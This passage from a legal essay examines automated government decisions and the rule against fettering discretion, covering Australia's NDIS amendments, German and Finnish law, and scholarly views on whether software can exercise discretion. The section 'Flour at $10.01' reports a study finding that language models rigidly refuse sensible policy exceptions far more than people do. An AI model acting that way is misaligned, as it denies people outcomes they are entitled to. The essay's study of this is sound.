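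The chief executive can still decide a case in the ordinary way after arranging for automation, and can delegate that power, so staff could take a difficult case before the program reaches it. A reviewer can also still reconsider a program's decision if the NDIS Act gives a right to review that kind of decision. The amendments do not create a right of review where the Act gives none.

Other safeguards have limited legal force. The chief executive must take all reasonable steps to ensure that a program does only what the chief executive could validly do, and any notice the Act already requires must state that a program was involved. A breach of either duty does not by itself invalidate the action. The government defended this rule on the ground that legal uncertainty over thousands of daily payments would be disruptive. According to the memorandum, the clause will not affect judicial review,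 and under a note in the Act, an action may still be invalid even if the chief executive took every reasonable step. A participant therefore cannot have a decision overturned just because the agency failed to test the program, but can still argue that the decision itself was unlawful.

### What scrutiny changed

The Senate committee received the institute's submission in May and recommended in August that Parliament pass the bill. By then the government had made some changes, including the seven-day publication rule. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists the Senate's amendments of 18 August, none of which alters the automation provisions. One amendment addresses a known failing of Robodebt by requiring the agency to explain why it thinks a participant owes a debt and to allow 28 days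 for a reply before deciding whether to recover the debt.

The institute's main proposal was for the Act to provide that officials should generally not automate discretion, evaluative judgement or the forming of a state of mind, except where automation clearly benefits the person affected. The proposal did not succeed. The institute also noted that every example in the original memorandum involved rejecting a claim. The revised memorandum includes the approval of cheap equipment as an example, but the Act itself does not distinguish between automated approvals and rejections.

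The distinction between automatic approvals and automatic refusals deserved more attention. An automatic approval can cost public money, but the applicant does not need a hearing. An automatic refusal may overlook what is unusual about a case. A rule could have let programs grant requests in listed circumstances and sent every proposed refusal of a discretionary request to an official. This would have kept much of the time saving while leaving the applicant someone to persuade.

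### Germany and Finland

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, which took effect in 2017, allows an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits this and the decision involves neither *Ermessen* nor *Beurteilungsspielraum*. *Ermessen* is discretion over what to do once the legal conditions are met, as when an official "may" pay a grant. *Beurteilungsspielraum* is a margin of judgement over whether the conditions are met, within which courts defer to the authority. The marking of a state examination is a standard example.

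The ban in section 35a covers only fully automated decisions, so it does not apply if an official confirms a program's recommendation, even if that takes only two seconds. German courts can still set aside a decision if the official never used the discretion, but it is hard for the claimant to prove what happened inside the office. Tax and social security have separate rules, under which the test is whether there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. Those rules do not repeat the express exclusion of discretion. Because section 35a is ordinary legislation, the German parliament can also make an exception to it in a later statute.

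Finland's rules came after criticism of its tax authority, which had automated decisions on a large scale without a clear legal basis. Since May 2023, section 53e of the Finnish Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority decide a matter automatically if the authority has assessed in advance that nothing in the matter requires "case-by-case consideration". If part of the matter does require it, an official can assess that part and let the system complete the decision. The person affected must normally be able to ask the authority, free of charge, to reconsider the decision, and a human must handle that request.

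The Finnish test depends on what a particular kind of case requires, while the German test depends on what kind of power the statute confers. The Finnish rule is therefore more flexible, because a discretionary power can produce thousands of cases that need no individual judgment. It also relies heavily on the authority to recognise the cases that do need it. Under a rule like Finland's, the Dutch benefits office could have concluded in good faith that its childcare cases were suitable for full automation.

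New Zealand's government has promised something similar. When a bill to extend automation in the welfare system passed in May 2026, the responsible minister said that programs would decide only straightforward matters that "do not require discretion" (New Zealand Government, *Improving welfare system efficiency*, 2026). Her statement describes how the government intends to use the law, but it is not a legal limit.

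### A late claim with a reasonable cause

These rules are easy to apply to discretionary decisions that nobody would automate, such as whether to fund a new community centre, but harder to apply to missed deadlines. Suppose a statute gives people 90 days to claim a travel payment, and provides that an official "may accept a late claim if satisfied that the claimant had reasonable cause". Rosa claims on day 97 and explains in the comments box that her sister, who handled her paperwork, had died.

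In Germany the word "may" creates a discretion, so section 35a would rule out a fully automated refusal. The answer would be less certain if the statute instead said that an official *must* accept a claim made late for reasonable cause. German courts usually treat a vague condition like this as having one right answer, which they can review in full, so the official would have neither discretion nor a protected margin of judgement. Section 35a would then allow full automation if another law permitted it. Germany has a similar rule, under which an authority must excuse a person who was prevented from meeting a statutory deadline through no fault of their own.

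Rosa would still have some protection, because section 24 of the same German Act requires an authority that uses automation to consider important facts that the automatic process would miss. In practice, someone would have to read her comment. This protection comes from the duty to investigate her case, not from the ban on automating discretion.

The Finnish rule applies more directly to the example. Under either wording, deciding whether a death in the family explains a week's delay requires case-by-case consideration, so an official would have to assess the excuse. The system could then calculate the payment and send the letter.

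An instrument of the Australian kind might require a program to accept any claim that was late because the agency's website had failed on the last day, or any late claim from someone whom hospital records showed as an inpatient at the deadline. A computer can check both facts, and it is hard to imagine a good reason to refuse such claims. The agency might then add a rule to refuse every late claim with an empty comments box, which a computer can check just as easily. But an empty box is poor evidence that the claimant had no excuse, because they may not have known that an excuse would help, or may have been too ill to write one.

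Rosa's claim would meet none of these conditions, so a person would read it. If the form had no comments box, the program could not distinguish her case from any other late claim. Objective conditions are reliable only if the agency has collected the facts that might take a case outside them.

### Does a deeming provision cure fettering?

On a narrower reading, a deeming provision only determines who counts as the decision-maker. If the law treats a program's refusal as the Secretary's, the refusal must be judged as the Secretary's, and a Secretary who refused every request of a certain kind without regard to its merits would have fettered the discretion. On this reading, the provision helps the claimant by giving her a decision to challenge. Brennan and colleagues quote the New South Wales Ombudsman, who wrote in 2021 that if automation stops an administrator from exercising genuine discretion,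 the system's "outputs will be unlawful".

The other answer starts from the standard justification for the rule, legislative intent. If Parliament knows that programs apply fixed rules and authorises a program to exercise the discretion, a court can no longer assume that Parliament wanted an official to decide case by case. If the court still insisted on individual consideration of every case, the authorisation would have almost no effect.

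Clauses like section 6A are better read narrowly. Parliament allowed programs to be used wherever the Secretary makes decisions, and most of those decisions apply fixed rates and tests. The clause is therefore useful even if it removes no discretion, so there is no need to read it as abolishing a long-standing protection by implication.

The 2026 NDIS amendments are more difficult because Parliament expressly mentioned discretion and provided for circumstances in which a determination "must always" go one way. A participant would probably lose if her only complaint was that nobody had looked at her claim individually, because the Act permits that. But the chief executive may specify only outcomes that he or she could lawfully reach in person, and the government told Parliament that the usual rights to judicial review would continue. If the instrument required a program to refuse all claims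 with a certain feature, and the participant could show a circumstance that any lawful decision-maker would have had to consider, she would have a good argument that the instrument went beyond section 59D, or at least that her case did not belong under it.

The override complicates her argument because the agency could reply that the chief executive remained free to substitute a better decision, so the policy had an exception. Under *British Oxygen*, the success of that reply should depend on whether a participant's letter can actually reach the chief executive and what happens to it there. The agency's annual reports must now describe the kinds of substitutions made and the kinds of automated action found to be wrong. If a report showed almost no substitutions in a year with several hundred thousand claims a day, it would be useful evidence for a claimant.

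### Proposals for a general law

Australia has no general statute on automated decisions, and agencies have obtained their powers one Act at a time. The Robodebt royal commission recommended in 2023 that the government consider a consistent legal framework and an audit body. The framework would include standards for explaining decisions, reviewing them and publishing algorithms. The Ombudsman later applied these standards to the aged-care tool. The government accepted the recommendation to consider legislation, as iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported.

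These measures would help someone discover a fetter but would not prohibit one, because the recommendation does not distinguish between discretionary powers and duties. An agency could still publish a completely rigid rule, explain it well and offer a review by an official who had to apply the same rule.

According to Brennan and colleagues, the Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework in late 2024 but had published no report or recommendations by May 2026. In July the government put the Attorney-General in charge of the work as part of its AI safety priorities. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* quotes the aim of "fair, accurate and transparent government decision-making", but reports no rule about discretion. In the same article, Edward Santow, a former human rights commissioner who co-wrote the submission, warned that automated NDIS decisions would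 become harder to review. Parliament passed the NDIS amendments the month after the government announced that it would develop the framework. This supports the institute's complaint that agencies seek authority first and general safeguards come later, if at all.

The institute's proposal goes further than the others to protect human discretion. It would apply the general rule against automating evaluative decisions to the NDIS, let ordinary officers replace a program's result, and have the government audit all existing deeming provisions. The Senate's aged-care override bill is similar but covers a single scheme. It would require that assessment tools "support, not replace" professional judgement.

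Parliament has required an independent review, starting in October 2027, of the NDIS amendments and an earlier set of changes. The Act lists the effect on participants' review and appeal rights among the matters the review must cover, but does not list automation itself.

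## Whether learning systems and language models can exercise discretion

Under Australia's disability insurance amendments, officials must write down the conditions that a program will apply. Agencies can also use learned models, which work out from past cases how much weight to give each fact, and language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can read and answer a letter. Neither needs a person to list every exception in advance. Legal scholars disagree about whether this lets them exercise a discretion that a decision tree can't, and experiments on language models give some reason to doubt that those models can.

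### A claim from a hospital bed

Suppose a statute gives people 28 days after losing a job to claim a benefit, and provides that an official "may accept a late claim if there was good reason for the delay". The agency's policy recognises two good reasons, a death in the family and a failure of the agency's website. Omar has emergency surgery on day 20 and claims from hospital on day 30. He explains in a letter that he was too ill to claim sooner. The official has discretion and the list is only a policy, so the lawfulness of a refusal depends on whether Omar's letter can reach someone able to depart from that policy.

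A program with hand-written rules compares the two dates, finds that the claim is two days late, and checks whether Omar ticked either of the listed reasons. He didn't, so it refuses the claim. The form has no field for a hospital stay, and nobody opens the letter. The agency could add a field for patients, but the program would still refuse a mother who missed the deadline because she was at her son's bedside.

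A learned model can lead to the refusal of Omar's claim even if officials have always been generous to patients. Suppose the agency's past cases include 1,000 claims that were two days late. Hospital patients made 100 of these, and officials accepted 95. Officials accepted 225 of the other 900. They learned about the hospital stays from letters, but the agency's database, from which the model learned, recorded only dates, ages and payment types. If age and payment type make no difference, the model puts Omar's chance of acceptance at 320 in 1,000, or 32 per cent, and a program that refuses everyone below 50 per cent refuses him. If the database had recorded hospital stays, the model would have put his chance at 95 per cent.

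Omar's score left out his hospital stay because somebody had decided, long before he fell ill, what the database would record. *Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems* describes a general pattern in which discretion seems to move from front-line officials to system designers, data choices and the objectives set for a model. Recording hospital stays would correct Omar's score, but it would still only predict what officials usually did. It would therefore repeat their regular mistakes and be a poor guide when someone gave a reason that officials had hardly ever seen.

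A language model can read the letter and connect the surgery with the missed deadline, without needing a special field or records of earlier patients. But if the agency has told it to apply the written policy, it may reply that it is sorry to learn of Omar's illness and that the policy allows only two reasons, in which case the letter has made no difference. London County Council also apologised when it told the pamphlet seller in *Corrie* that it could make no exceptions.

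### Flour at $10.01

*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) tested whether language models depart from a stated policy when people would. The study used ten short scenarios, each with a policy and a case that broke it, and varied the size of the breach across six levels. In one scenario, a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake has asked you not to pay more than $10, but the shop charges between $10.01 and $25, depending on the version. The study gave the scenarios to 303 people in the United States and to 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

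At $10.01, 92.3 per cent of people bought the flour, whereas the models generally refused. People also became stricter as the breach grew. Most approved a delivery 0.01 miles outside a company's delivery area, but 90.6 per cent refused one 15 miles outside it. The size of the breach affected the models much less. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 combinations of scenario and level, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48.

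DiSorbo and colleagues then tried to bring the models closer to human judgement. Prompting them to apply an ethical theory mostly produced more elaborate refusals. When told to use virtue ethics, GPT-4o answered that paying the extra cent could be "a minor breach of integrity". Prompting a model to reason step by step helped slightly, and fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, helped much more. The table shows the average gap between the models' refusal rates and people's.

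| Model | Method | Average gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 45.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Step-by-step reasoning | 40.6 |
| GPT-4o | None | 42.6 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuning on yes-or-no answers | 29.3 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuning on people's explanations | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 37.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Fine-tuning on yes-or-no answers | 16.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Fine-tuning on people's explanations | 21.9 |

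GPT-4o needed only 50 explanations per scenario, although its fine-tuning results cover only four or five of the ten scenarios. Explanations helped GPT-4o far more than bare answers did, but bare answers helped Gemini more, so the experiment does not establish that a model has to learn people's reasons. The training also carried over to scenarios other than the one used for training, where the average gap was 23.6 points for GPT-4o and 15.8 for Gemini. The researchers also checked whether the models had simply learned to refuse less often, and concluded that the models had not.

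The gaps somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. The human figures reflect differences between people, while the models' figures come from asking each model the same question repeatedly, often with randomness turned off. If 60 per cent of people approve a delivery and a model always approves it, the gap is 40 points even though the model agrees with the majority. This difference in method does not explain the flour result, where the models disagreed with nearly everyone.

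A larger difficulty for lawyers is that a decision the public agrees with may not be a lawful exercise of discretion. In another scenario, 79.1 per cent of people approved immediate welfare benefits for a family whose income was one dollar over the limit. If a legislature had set that limit, an official would have no power to approve the payment, and a model would be right to refuse it. The prompt for a scenario about returning a torn shirt included the shop's policy but not whether staff could depart from it. An agency could tell its model that the policy is not binding and that the statute allows any good reason. It would need to test whether this changed the results on its own cases with its current model, because the models in this experiment date from 2024 and 2025.

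A sympathetic paragraph about Omar's surgery in a refusal would not prove that the surgery could have affected the outcome. But an agency can test this by running the claim through the model again with one fact changed, which it can't do with an official's memory. If Omar's claim failed with every serious excuse the testers could invent, that would be good evidence of a fetter.

### Whether discretion needs a person

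Sancho McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, argues that an algorithm is never itself a "site of discretion". The argument concerns Canadian law and has three main premises:

1. Discretion is a way of deciding, and not just freedom to pick an outcome. The decision-maker must reason in good faith about the particular person and commit afresh to what the law means in that person's case.
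2. An algorithm does not do this. Its results stay within boundaries fixed in advance, and any unpredictable variation is randomness, not judgement.
3. A legislature that grants a discretion often expects somebody to exercise it.

An algorithm should therefore decide alone only where the law leaves little or no discretion, as with dog licences in Vancouver. Otherwise it should be a tool for a human decision-maker. McCann imagines an animal shelter that uses an algorithm to recommend whether to approve applications to adopt a dog. On this view, an employee exercises discretion if she looks at the points the algorithm has highlighted, reads the rest of the form for any reason to disagree, and follows the recommendation after finding none.

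Her freedom to disagree has to be real. McCann therefore warns agencies against making such tools compulsory without the legislature's direction, or setting workloads that staff can't meet without them. McCann draws on *Tremblay* (1992), in which the Supreme Court of Canada objected to a tribunal's practice of referring cases to meetings of its full membership. The meetings were meant to produce a consensus among people who were not responsible for deciding the case.

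The best objection is that much official work also consists of applying criteria fixed in advance. *Conceptualizing Automated Decision-Making in Organizational Contexts* gives the example of an official who awards five scholarships under a process so detailed that it should not matter who runs it. This process is also algorithmic, but *British Oxygen* would allow it if someone remained willing to listen to an unusual applicant. McCann could reply that a person can stop and think about an odd application. This ability distinguishes the official from a decision tree or a learned score, but less clearly from a language model that can respond to facts nobody listed.

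McCann also argues that a decision-maker should be able to feel what is at stake, and writes that "an algorithm does not cry; an algorithm does not die". This would rule out even a language model that dealt perfectly with Omar's letter. The argument is a serious one about who should hold public power, but the rule against fettering requires less, since even a bored clerk can consider something new. The *Pintarich* majority's requirement of a mental process is better legal support for excluding language models, though a legislature can remove that requirement by statute. If it did, a language model that could change its answer in response to Omar's reasons might serve him better than a clerk with no authority to depart from the policy.

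### Using the existing grounds of review

Marion Oswald and Jennifer Cobbe, two British legal scholars, treat the official who holds the power as answerable for a decision made with software. Courts already ask whether officials kept an open mind, considered the right facts and made the decision themselves, and they can ask the same about an official who relied on a model. Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, draws on articles by both scholars in *AI and Public Law* (2025), a lecture to government lawyers.

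Sales cites Oswald's 2018 article for the point that an official must not refuse to consider relevant facts that an algorithm was not trained to handle, which is Omar's situation. He cites Cobbe's 2019 article when he suggests that courts may find automated systems unsuitable for powers that need case-by-case decisions or exceptions. Oswald also proposed questions for courts to ask about a model's output, including whether the inputs have a justifiable link to the decision's purpose, how accurate the system is in live use, and how important the facts outside the model are. An official who relied on Omar's 32 per cent would struggle to answer the last question, because the model did not include the reason for his delay.

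Butler (2025), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, doubts that the rule against unlawful delegation is much of a constraint. English courts focus on who made the final decision. In *New College London*, a case about student visas, colleges issued confirmations that counted as strong evidence for an applicant. The Supreme Court found no unlawful delegation because immigration officials kept "the last word". By that reasoning, an official who signs off a model's recommendations has not delegated the decision, even if a private developer made the choices that shaped those recommendations.

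Butler sees more promise in *Noon v Matthews* (2014), about the authority that manages the River Cam in Cambridge. The High Court held that the authority could leave individual prosecutions of punt operators to its river manager but had to set the general prosecution policy itself. A similar rule for software might require senior officials to choose a model's data and decide which kinds of error to tolerate.

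This objection is much stronger against the law on delegation than against the rule on fettering. Butler also discusses *Lavender*, in which a housing minister had a policy of refusing permission to extract minerals from certain land whenever the agriculture minister objected. The housing minister made the final decision, but the court held it unlawful because the agriculture minister's objection had displaced every other consideration. An official who always adopts a model's score is in much the same position, though this can be hard to prove, as applicants found with Chinook in Canada. The *Noon* approach would not be enough for Omar either, because a minister could personally approve the database fields and the 50 per cent threshold without anyone reading Omar's letter.

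### Letting software choose whom to inspect

In *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, Juan Carlos Covilla (2024) argues that software can make some discretionary decisions by itself. He imagines a local health authority that has to check fruit vendors but can't visit them all at once. Choosing which vendor to inspect is a discretionary decision, and an inspector might base it on a hunch, experience or patterns in earlier visits.

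He argues that exercising discretion sometimes requires only finding correlations, not reasoning about causes or studying someone's circumstances. Learned models do this well, he says, so a properly trained one can reach results similar to an official's. He adds that when he wrote, the European Union, Spain and the United States, unlike Germany, had no general ban on using AI this way. He concludes that the authority may leave the choice of shop to a model.

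Covilla proposes limiting full automation to technical assessments. Agencies should not use it to make policy choices or where the result could harm a person's rights, and people should decide any challenge to the outcome. A model could therefore choose the fruit shop, but an official would have to decide whether to fine the owner or close the business. Nor could an agency fully automate the refusal of Omar's benefit, because that could deprive him of money he needs.

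The weakest step is the claim that choosing one shop over another does not affect the owner's rights. The Dutch benefits office's risk model only selected people for checks, yet those checks could lead to ruinous repayments. A model trained on past inspections might keep sending inspectors to the same neighbourhoods because earlier inspectors had mostly looked there. The proposal works better for assigning staff in a transport system, another of his examples, though an employee might still have a good reason to need a different shift.

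Covilla also considers the worry that an algorithm commits an agency in advance. He replies that the responsible official has authorised it, and that learned models change with new training much as people learn from experience. Authorisation establishes who is responsible, but it does not ensure that anyone keeps an open mind. New training, like the updates that the Italian judges wanted, would come too late to help Omar. In the same article, Covilla more usefully suggests that people could highlight the points they want considered, and that a human could step in if the algorithm was not built to handle them.

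### Where judicial review falls short

Sales thinks the rule against fettering may make it unlawful to automate a discretionary power without oversight by the person who holds it. Software could still help by raising "red flags" for an official to examine. He suggests such a system could be lawful if a human can show that they exercised meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to change the decision, and considered all the relevant data.

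He is less confident that the usual procedure of judicial review can test whether this has happened. English judges normally decide these cases on written evidence. They seldom hear experts cross-examined or order an agency to disclose documents. A claimant must apply promptly and in any event within three months, although a court can extend the time. Omar would have to discover that the model took no account of his letter, obtain documents about its design and find an expert to explain them. Hundreds of other people might have the same complaint, but the court has no formal process for examining all the claims that involve one algorithm together.

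Sales proposes that agencies explain their systems before a claim begins, and that courts extend deadlines more readily and use pilot cases to resolve shared problems. If there are signs of a systemic fault, a court could require the agency to explain how its system works in general, not just in the individual case. He is wary of asking judges to decide whether a whole system carries an unacceptable risk of unfairness, an approach the Supreme Court rejected in 2021.

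These changes would make a fetter easier to prove, but his conditions for lawful oversight leave a practical problem. If an official has to consider all the relevant data in every claim, the software saves little work. If the official only glances at each file, the oversight may become the "token gesture" that Sales warns against. *British Oxygen* offers a way to avoid both outcomes, because only people with something new to say need close attention. The agency then needs a reliable way to find those people, which the lecture covers only in general terms.

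### What a referral has to achieve

Many systems could refer difficult cases to an official, but Omar's might not look difficult. An agency that sends only scores between 40 and 60 per cent for review would miss his case, which scored 32 per cent. The model cannot detect that the decisive fact is missing from its data. Referring every proposed refusal in which the claimant has given an explanation that the system cannot assess would be safer. The agency would also have to tell people that they can explain a delay.

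A language model may be more useful for finding these explanations than for ruling on them. It could read every letter and flag any that gives a reason the policy does not mention, so that staff can decide whether to make an exception. It would sometimes miss one, so staff should also read a sample of the letters it did not flag.

The official then needs to see what Omar wrote if she is to do more than repeat the refusal. A summary that reads "reason not covered by policy" would give her the model's conclusion but leave out the surgery. She also needs to know that she may accept a reason outside the policy, and to have the authority to do so.

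She also needs enough time and some willingness to disagree with the software. Butler describes how a voice-recognition algorithm classified 97 per cent of 58,000 English-language test results as fraudulent. The Home Office relied on these classifications to withdraw thousands of student visas, although the figure was implausibly high. McCann cites research in which a risk-assessment algorithm helped people estimate risk more accurately but may also have made them more cautious, leading to more negative decisions. An agency could reduce the software's influence by having the official read Omar's letter before she sees his score.

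She may still refuse Omar, for example because hospital records show that he filled in a long insurance form on day 26. That refusal could be lawful even though the result is the same as the program's, because she considered his reason and could have accepted it.
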